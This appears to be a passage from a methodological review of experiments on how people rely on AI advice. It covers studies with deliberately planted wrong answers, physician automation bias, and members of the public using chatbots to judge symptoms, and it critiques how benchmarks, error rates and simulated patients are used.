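In Emma's example, the AI's chance of being right in each case was given, but in an experiment, researchers have to estimate it. This is easy if there are only a few kinds of case and each comes up often. But every hotel review has different text. If researchers treat each review as its own kind of case, they will estimate the AI's chance of being right as 1 if it was right about that review and 0 if it was wrong. Their ideal decision-maker will then know in advance which verdicts to reject.

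This is overfitting, which means mistaking chance features of one dataset for a general pattern. Guo and colleagues use the resulting score as an upper bound on the benchmark. Comparing people with this score grades them by outcome again, because they can reach it only by choosing correctly every time either they or the AI is right.

For a lower bound, Guo and colleagues sort similar cases into groups and let the ideal decision-maker see only which group a case belongs to. An ideal decision-maker who saw each case in full could ignore the finer details and do at least as well. With too many groups, the overfitting would return, so they form the groups on one part of the data and check the scores on the rest.

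Emma's example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the researchers sort her 100 cases imperfectly. The first group contains 50 good cases and 10 weak ones, and the second contains the other 10 good cases and 30 weak ones. The AI is right in 43 of the 60 cases in the first group and 17 of the 40 in the second, so the best strategy is to follow it only in the first group.

| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Benchmark | Best score at Emma's reliance level | Decisions lost through reliance | Decisions lost through discrimination |
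|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect groups (lower bound) | 66 | 64.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| True probabilities | 76 | 72 | 4 | 18 |
| Every outcome (upper bound) | 100 | 90 | 10 | 36 |

Emma scores 54 whichever benchmark researchers use. With the upper bound, they would attribute the loss of 36 correct decisions to poor discrimination, twice the true number, because they would be comparing her with someone who could foresee chance events. Dividing the loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline can hide this overestimate. Her discrimination loss would then be 1.75 with the lower bound and 0.9 with the upper bound, so it would look smallest with the least realistic benchmark. Researchers should therefore report the undivided losses too.

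Guo and colleagues used the upper bound for their main results. They repeated the analysis with the lower bound and reached the same conclusions, including that discrimination was the main source of loss on the LSAT questions. This is reassuring, but the check seems to test only whether a pattern held for new participants, not whether it held for new questions. They describe splitting the data at random, and with only 20 questions, each answered by many people, the same questions would appear in both parts. Keeping some questions entirely out of the first part would test whether the pattern held for new questions, though 20 is a small number to divide.

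### What participants need to know

The ideal decision-maker knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case, but participants may have no way of finding out. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best choice.

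Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment in which an AI system predicts whether flights will be delayed, and participants decide whether to book. Participants learn that the AI is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction, but they don't learn how common delays are or exactly what the confidence figure means. If participants who also see explanations of the predictions follow more wrong ones, the researchers may conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues argue that even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out which predictions to follow.

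Participants also need to know what counts as a good result. In another version of the example, a participant who books gains $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. One who does not book loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and gains $0.80 if it is late. Not booking is the better choice if the chance of delay exceeds about 36%. A participant who knows that the chance is 40% but doesn't know the payoffs would probably book, because the flight is more likely to be on time than late. The researchers would then see that choice as irrational.

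Few studies meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021, of which 39 used tasks with a right answer and could be judged against it. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition to support such conclusions. Only seven consistently analysed decisions with the same scoring rule they used to pay participants.

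The LSAT experiment shows how easily such gaps arise. Its interface rescaled the AI's confidence in its top two answers to add up to 100%. If the model gave the four answers probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, participants would see 57% for the first. Anyone who took that as the chance that the answer was right would rely on it too much because of the display. Guo and colleagues also gave every correct answer the same value, but participants earned bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy on top of $0.30 for each correct answer.

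Researchers can also mislead participants by changing how often the AI is right. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the classifier was generally 86% accurate but was right on only half the reviews participants saw. Someone who expected 86% accuracy would have had good reason to follow nearly all its advice, but would have appeared to over-rely on it.

If participants do have enough information, researchers can look for the step at which they go wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four kinds of loss, which a patient with a chatbot might suffer as follows:

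- **Prior loss:** she starts with a mistaken idea of how common her illness is or how often the chatbot is right.
- **Receiver loss:** she misses or misreads something in its answer.
- **Updating loss:** she understands the answer but gives it too much or too little weight.
- **Optimisation loss:** she judges the risks correctly but chooses the wrong action.

Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss can include any of these. To begin separating them, researchers could ask participants for the probability that the AI is right and pay them by a rule that rewards honest estimates, such as one based on the Brier score. If a participant puts that probability at 30%, thinks her own answer is more likely to be right and still follows the AI, her mistake is in choosing rather than in judging the advice.

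It is hard to meet this standard without making an experiment less realistic. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain rarely know how accurate it is on that subject, and few could put a number on how bad each outcome would be. Giving participants this information makes their decisions easier to grade but less like the ones they make at home. Hullman and colleagues do not object to experiments that leave this information out. A randomised experiment can still show that people decide more accurately with an AI than without it, but the researchers should not describe either group's decisions as irrational.

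A study could tell one randomly chosen group how often the AI is right on each kind of question and leave another group to guess, as real users must. If the informed group followed much less wrong advice and just as much right advice, missing information would largely explain the uninformed group's errors. If both groups made the same errors, publishing a chatbot's accuracy would probably not help much.

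## Giving people advice that is wrong on purpose

A good AI adviser makes too few mistakes to study, so researchers often arrange for some of its advice to be wrong. They pick questions the system gets wrong, instruct it to give wrong answers, or alter its answers by hand. This lets them control how often the advice is wrong and who sees the wrong answers.

### How many errors are enough

If each participant judges 20 cases and the advice is wrong in 10% of them, 300 participants give 600 responses to wrong advice, two each. That is enough to estimate the group's average rate of following wrong advice. If that rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points, or somewhat more because two responses from the same person are not independent.

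Two wrong answers are far too few to measure one person's reliance, because a participant can follow only 0%, 50% or 100% of them. Someone with an even chance of following each one will score 0% a quarter of the time and 100% another quarter, so about half of a group of identical people would look either perfectly vigilant or completely gullible. Leaving the errors to chance adds another problem. If each of 20 answers has a separate 10% chance of being wrong, about 12% of participants will see no errors at all.

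The 600 observations are also less informative if everyone sees the same two errors, since one of them may be unusually easy to spot. Researchers can avoid this by rotating the errors, so that each of the 20 cases comes with wrong advice for 30 of the 300 participants.

Raising the error rate to 50% would give each person ten wrong answers, and many researchers choose a rate well above what a good system would produce. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were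 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against applying these numbers directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

### Questions chosen because the AI fails

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, went further and made nearly all the advice wrong. Across five online experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank.

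In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later studies showed one of three stored answers to each question, chosen at random. Participants had to ask for the advice except in Study 4, where it appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

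| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | | |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | | |
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

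When AI advice was available, people almost stopped declining to answer, whether or not they had asked for it. They also got fewer questions right. Declined questions count as not correct in the last two columns, but the drop is just as clear among the answers people gave. In Study 3, 41% of unpaid participants' answers were right without AI, and 11% were right with it.

Unpaid participants with AI scored about as well as they would have by copying all of its suggestions. One of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, matches the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Another, that the football kit is white with dark blue trim, partly matches it. Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore be right about 6% of the time, or 11% if the white kit counted.

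Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Those paid for accuracy averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Everyone rated their confidence after every question, so the averages without AI include many questions that people declined to answer. Those questions explain little of the gap, because even if unpaid participants had rated all of them at zero, their average for the questions they did answer would be only about 36.

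### When declining is the better choice

The option to decline to answer matters in studies of medical and legal advice because the safest response to uncertainty is often to wait or ask a professional. If participants have to pick an answer, researchers can't see whether the advice made them less willing to wait or ask.

Whether declining is wise depends on what a right answer is worth and what a wrong one costs. If a right answer gains *g*, a wrong one loses *l* and declining brings nothing, a person with probability *p* of being right should answer when

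*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, or *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a correct answer gains $0.10 and a wrong one loses $0.10, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a wrong treatment does nine times as much harm as the right one does good, the threshold is 90%. Unpaid participants lost nothing by being wrong, so even a poor guess was worth entering, and the AI gave everyone an answer they could enter.

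The paid conditions are therefore a better test. At the stated rates, participants in Study 3 who had AI would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, and those without it about 3 cents. Anyone who declined all six would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people's readiness to answer cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This follows only if participants could have known how unreliable the advice was. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots, the chatbots were often right on all but the hardest question. Someone used to such chatbots could reasonably have expected the advice to be right more than half the time.

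The researchers also infer that people gave up right answers they knew or could have worked out, but some of the drop in accuracy may come from people replacing a vague, lucky guess with a specific error. For a question about which vehicle a character drives, the list of acceptable answers includes "a car", and for one about a character's pet it includes "a cat". A participant working alone could easily guess these, while one who copied advice that the vehicle was a Fiat 500 would be wrong.

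It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI, because no group saw the same wrong answers from another source, such as a stranger or a search engine. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with older research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. But the people in that research already had an opinion, whereas the participants in this study probably had none on many of the film questions.

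Even the baseline rate of declining to answer depends on how researchers ask. Without AI, unpaid participants declined 17% of questions in Study 2 and between 32% and 44% in the other studies. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating after each question encouraged people to guess. Researchers who want to measure both confidence and willingness to decline may need a separate group for each.

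### What paying for accuracy changed

Payment made people use the AI less. In Study 2, paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. In all three studies with payment, participants who had AI got more answers right when they were paid. They also declined more often in Studies 3 and 4, where they were reminded of the payment rule at every question, but not detectably in Study 2, where the rule was explained once.

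The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining. They found no detectable sign of this and concluded that AI and payment acted largely independently. That conclusion depends on measuring the effect in percentage points. In Study 3, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without AI (from 31.7% to 40.7%) and by a similar 6 points with it (from 1.7% to 7.8%). In relative terms, the share rose by about a quarter without AI and more than fourfold with it. Payment could therefore have had a stronger effect on people with AI, even though very few of them declined with or without payment.

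The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret. When almost all the advice is wrong, anything that makes people ignore it will improve their answers, whether they have become more discerning or just more suspicious. Under-reliance can hardly show up, because there is almost no good advice to reject, so someone who rejects all AI advice will score very well.

The same suspicion could do more harm than good when the AI is usually right. Suppose a warning makes people reject 20 of every 100 answers they would otherwise have followed, regardless of whether the answers are right. If all 100 are wrong, the warning prevents 20 mistakes. If 90 are right, it prevents two mistakes and makes people reject 18 right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

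### Randomising whether the advice is right

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) mixed right and wrong advice. Their 1,372 participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

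In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. A third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would help. Half of them earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. All 450 also solved one problem without AI.

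| Share of problems solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. About half of the advice was wrong, and people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the problems overall, more than those working alone. If these two effects stayed the same at any error rate, the chatbot would have to be wrong more than about 64% of the time to lower overall accuracy. The film experiments could measure only the harm from wrong advice.

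Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The change in accuracy is a better measure of that influence. Assuming that access to the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the problems where they consulted it.

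Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer, so they can't distinguish people who barely checked the answer from people who read the explanation carefully and missed the mistake. In their third experiment, people were about equally confident in their answers whether the advice had been right or wrong. This is worrying either way, but it doesn't show how carefully they checked the advice.

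The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. They solved fewer problems, both with and without AI, but followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72% versus 75%).

Shaw and Nave included right advice as well as wrong advice, so unlike Marcoccia and colleagues, they could check whether money and feedback made people suspicious of all advice. Money and feedback seem to have helped people tell the two apart. When people consulted the chatbot, the share of wrong answers they followed fell from 80.0% to 57.7% with money and feedback, while the share of right answers they followed rose slightly, from 87.6% to 92.2%.

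Money and feedback seem to have made people better at the problems without making wrong advice any less harmful compared with having none. They raised accuracy by 15 points when the advice was wrong and by 22 points when there was no AI. Compared with having no AI, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 19 points with money and feedback and by 12 points without them. The difference between these two drops could be due to chance, since each person solved only one problem without AI.

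The experiment also cannot separate the effect of payment from the effect of feedback. Payment may have made people try harder, while from the feedback they learned when they had been wrong, and therefore that the chatbot made mistakes. People who ask a chatbot for medical or legal advice have plenty of motivation but rarely get feedback within seconds, so the effect of payment alone would be more relevant to them.

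### Planted errors in medical diagnosis

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of how far doctors defer to ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional medical resources.

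Half of the physicians received recommendations with no errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group a response came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
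|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about twice as large, or 28 points on the main score. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

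In the trial's registration, Akhtar (2025) treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. But part of the gap may come from correct recommendations helping one group, rather than from wrong ones harming the other. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy was 39.5 points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, and nearly two thirds of that difference was the benefit of correct advice. They could separate the benefit from the harm because some participants worked alone. The trial had no such group, so it is uncertain whether the physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done without ChatGPT.

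The trial is also small for a study of planted errors. Its 22 physicians each had three altered cases, for a total of 66 responses, and the physician had consulted ChatGPT in perhaps 46 of those. That is enough responses to detect a large average effect, but too few to show much about which errors physicians catch.

### Choosing an error rate and disclosing it

A high error rate can teach participants to doubt the advice. Suppose a woman has seen a chatbot answer nine out of ten questions correctly. In an experiment she gets six more answers and notices that three are wrong. The chatbot has now been right 12 times out of 16, so her estimate of its accuracy should fall from 90% to 75%. She would then be more careful than she is at home. This matters most for people who find out about the errors, either because they can recognise some of them, as physicians can, or because they receive feedback.

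A low error rate is more realistic and less likely to raise suspicion than a high one, but it can make following all the advice the sensible choice. Researchers could assign participants to different rates, such as 5%, 20% and 50%, and compare how they respond to the same wrong advice. They could also separately analyse each participant's response to the first wrong advice they receive, before earlier errors can make them suspicious. This gives one observation per participant, however many errors come later, but researchers need to vary which case has the first error.

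If participants are told the error rate, researchers don't have to guess what rate they expected, but participants are also warned to look for mistakes. Participants who know that exactly two of 20 answers are wrong can stop checking once they have found two. It is better to tell them that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and to select the wrong answers that way, even though some participants will then see none.

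The accuracy figure also has to describe the advice participants see. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations. But the benchmark score measured ChatGPT's own answers, and the researchers had altered half of the answers used in the trial. Only the ratings could have warned physicians about particular errors. Because the trial tested the score and ratings together, it does not show whether the score helped, had no effect or reduced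 the benefit of the ratings.

### Correcting the advice afterwards

Researchers who plant errors in advice send some participants away with false beliefs. Shaw and Nave debriefed everyone after the session. Marcoccia and colleagues mention no debriefing, but it matters little if someone keeps believing that a cartoon turtle is yellow. Warren and colleagues showed some participants a wrong dose of labetalol. Failing to correct that error would matter a great deal, because a few people in a large sample may take the drug or know someone who does.

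If the questions are medical or legal, participants need the right answer to each one on which they saw an error, because they could not tell from a general notice which advice to forget. Correcting each error immediately would be safest, but the feedback would change how people treat the remaining advice. Researchers can wait until the last answer if nobody is likely to act on the advice during the session. Online participants can close the page as soon as they finish, so researchers should show the corrections before the payment confirmation screen and also send them to anyone who drops out early.

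## Members of the public using chatbots to judge symptoms

In experiments with planted errors, researchers decide what advice people receive, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache influences the reply through the symptoms they mention and how they describe them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied such open conversations with 1,298 adults in the UK. The chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the full case. People who discussed the same cases with the same chatbots usually failed to name one in their final answers, and did so less often than people who used whatever sources they liked.

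### Ten cases and two questions

The researchers used ten vignettes, which are written cases that participants imagine themselves in. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Other cases involved a common cold, gallstones and a pulmonary embolism. Each vignette also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

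For each case, participants had to choose the healthcare service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency (A&E), or an ambulance. They also had to name all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

Three doctors revised each case until they all agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers merged the four lists, so a condition counted as relevant even if only one doctor listed it. A participant's answer was counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the merged list.

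Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each group had between 301 and 343 people, who each judged up to two cases, giving 600 responses per group.

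### Where the relevant condition got lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a user mentions one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

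The models' output included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when they received the whole vignette, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. Fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. Even if every user who named a relevant condition got it from the chatbot, about half of the conversations in which the chatbot mentioned one would have ended in an answer without it.

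A model's performance when tested by itself was a poor guide to how well people did with it. Command R+'s responses included relevant conditions least often when it was tested by itself and most often in conversations with users, yet its users seem to have named the fewest. The 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions per answer was 0.34 to 0.43 for its users, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o's users.

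The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would. The control group was also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions that the doctors had listed.

Using a chatbot made no detectable difference to how often people chose the right course of action. Across the experiment, people chose the right service in about 43% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate urgency. The test statistics imply that each chatbot group was within two percentage points of the control group, with a margin of error of nearly six points. A large benefit or harm is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. On their website, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off with online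 searches or their own judgement. This fairly summarises the results for naming conditions but is too strong for choosing where to go.

The chatbots' advice was also less useful on this question. Someone who always accepted Llama 3's own choice of service would have been right only 48.8% of the time. Other studies suggest that this is not unusual. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of studies that tested each on its own, found average accuracies of 58% to 70% for language models and 47% to 62% for lay people.

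### What it means to follow a conversation

The usual four outcomes of reliance don't fit conversations, because they assume that the advice is a single recommendation that is right or wrong before anyone sees it. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. According to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026), one mentioned the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly recommended going to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room.

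If researchers grade by outcome, someone who follows the second reply over-relies on the chatbot. But the reply might have been reasonable for a different message, such as one that left out the stiff neck. To separate these cases, doctors could grade each reply twice, first against the full vignette and then against only what the user typed. A reply that fails both tests is the chatbot's mistake. If it fails only against the full vignette, the chatbot was missing information, although it may still be at fault for not asking. Bean and colleagues have published their 1,800 conversations, so other researchers could do this without a new experiment.

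Conversation also makes discrimination harder to measure. Shaw and Nave randomised whether their chatbot was right, so the people who received right and wrong answers were otherwise alike. In an open conversation, people who describe their symptoms well will tend to get better advice and may also be better at judging it. If they follow more of the advice they receive, the reason could be their own medical knowledge rather than an ability to recognise a good reply.

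A chatbot's reply also often contains several suggestions. The chatbots in this experiment mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Users then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. This percentage is a better test of how well users chose than the number of relevant conditions they left out, because naming fewer conditions would lose some relevant ones even if users chose at random.

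Random choices from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time. Someone who always named one suggestion, and picked a relevant one whenever the conversation contained any, would have been right about 69% of the time. Users did only slightly better than random, closing about a seventh of the gap between these two scores. This may overstate how well they chose, since some of the right conditions could have come from their own knowledge. It may also understate it, since some of the "wrong" conditions may have been sensible possibilities that none of the four doctors listed.

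However, participants who left out a condition may not have rejected it. A GP on the research team writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they summarised their answer. People can also follow a chatbot's advice without naming the condition. For example, a man who goes to A&E because the chatbot mentioned bleeding has followed its advice, even if he gives "bad headache" as his reason. The list of conditions therefore partly measures what people understood and remembered. The course of action they chose is a closer measure of reliance, but the article does not report how often the chatbots recommended the right service during conversations, or how often people accepted the recommendation.

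### Failures to ask, to convey and to follow

A conversation about symptoms can fail in at least three ways, and each would need a different remedy. Nobody might ask about an important symptom, the user or the chatbot might fail to convey information, or the user might understand the advice but not follow it.

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, unprompted or because the chatbot asked. Several people narrowed the reply by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One user seems to have withheld information on purpose, to test the chatbot's suggestions against it.

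The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot first gave a right answer, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, it recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Thirty conversations are enough to find these problems but not to tell how common each one is.

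Doctors take a history to fill in missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. A test that gives the chatbot a complete vignette leaves out history-taking.

Users can also learn to consult a chatbot more effectively. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in China in which 2,113 residents consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. Half of them first had access to video lessons, each at most 30 seconds long, on matters such as how to start a conversation. This group had longer conversations, averaging 1,496 words against 1,222, and evaluators who read the conversations gave them higher scores for awareness of their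 health needs (2.95 against 2.34). People aged 40 or over gained twice as much as younger people. The lessons seem to have helped people have better consultations, but the trial is not yet evidence that they made better decisions, because everyone used the chatbot and the main measure came from the conversations.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came close to isolating the last step, deciding what to do with the advice. The study used 27 vignettes based on real patients' descriptions. The 600 participants, all in Germany, chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care, both before and after they saw advice. The researchers had obtained the advice beforehand, so participants did not have to ask or describe anything. They had pasted the whole vignette into ChatGPT with a standard question for one group, and entered the symptoms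 into Ada, a symptom-checking app, for the other.

| Share of right choices | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, all cases | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT, all cases | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada, self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| ChatGPT, self-care cases | 16.3% | 8.1% |

ChatGPT did not improve people's choices even though it had the complete description. Participants kept their first answer 83% of the time, and most who changed it chose more urgent care. This made them less accurate in the cases that needed no doctor, which they had mostly got wrong at first. Better descriptions of symptoms are therefore not always enough to improve people's choices, at least with the version of ChatGPT available in early 2024.

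The published counts are inconsistent, which makes it harder to tell whether people rejected good advice or followed bad advice. Kopka and colleagues report that 170 people in the Ada group had a wrong first answer and received correct advice, but an initial accuracy of 53.2% means that only about 141 people in the group were wrong at first. For ChatGPT, they give 38 out of 52 as 57%, when it is 73%. The relative measures of reliance would be useful here, but they need corrected data.

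Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used ChatGPT or Ada. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of possible diagnoses and decided to see a doctor quickly because they could not choose between them.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions or with a second language model playing the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both on their own cases, and neither predicted how people would do.

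The exam consisted of 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for doctors. But their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same case, and in several cases a model scored over 80% while its users scored under 20%. The weak relationship is partly due to noise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. Noise does not as easily explain why the models scored so much higher than their users.

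In the simulation, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. It was told to describe the symptoms in everyday language, invent nothing, and answer the same two questions with the chatbot's help. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time. The simulation reproduced some of the drop in accuracy from the model's own answers to the patient's, but the drop was much smaller than with real people.

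The simulated patients' results also failed to show which cases people would find difficult. If GPT-4o's simulated patients chose the right service 10 percentage points more often in one case than in another, its human users did so only about three points more often. For naming conditions, the simulated and human results were unrelated. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the simulated patients chose the right service in all ten attempts or in none. People vary much more, so repeating a simulation can make a result look more certain without making it more realistic.

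Li and colleagues' trial also allows a comparison between simulated and real participants, although they do not present it as one. Before recruiting residents, they tested the video lessons with virtual patients, and the lessons raised the awareness score by 1.25 points. With real people, the gain was 0.61 points, about half as large.

Simulated users may be too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 non-medical tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, and AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. It suggests combining simulators that reproduce different parts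 of human behaviour as a first step towards closing the gap.

Making a simulator sound human may not solve this. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared simulated patients with people acting as patients in respiratory cases. No model was closest to the human actors on every measure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest in reply length, for example, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in how often it repeated words. These measures all concern style, and a simulator could hesitate as often as a person does and still mention every symptom, which is the behaviour that matters most here. Simulated patients can probably reveal obvious chatbot failures, but a chatbot's success with them is weak evidence of how real users will do.

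### Imagined symptoms and a free choice of sources

Bean and colleagues' control group makes the comparison realistic, because people without a chatbot would usually use a search engine. But the researchers did not ask anyone to answer before looking for help, so they can't tell whether the chatbots made people worse at naming conditions or just helped them less than a search would have. Some people in the control group may also have used a chatbot without saying so.

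Participants were paid £2.25 each and had no symptoms of their own. With so little at stake, some may have skimmed a long reply and written down the first condition they remembered. But the control group was paid the same amount, so low motivation explains the difference between the groups only if it worsens performance more for people reading a chatbot's replies than for people reading a website.

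The vignettes could have made the task easier or harder than real life. They put the symptoms into words, which patients have to do for themselves, but they also limited what participants could tell the chatbot. If a chatbot asks whether pressing on the stomach hurts, a patient can try it, while a participant can only check whether the vignette mentions it. This puts a chatbot that asks good questions at a disadvantage, and the problem may grow as chatbots get better at asking them.

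Ten cases are also a small sample of what people ask about, and Bean and colleagues chose common conditions whose symptoms they could describe without technical terms. They acknowledge that the results might differ for rarer conditions or less typical symptoms.

### Newer chatbots and real patients

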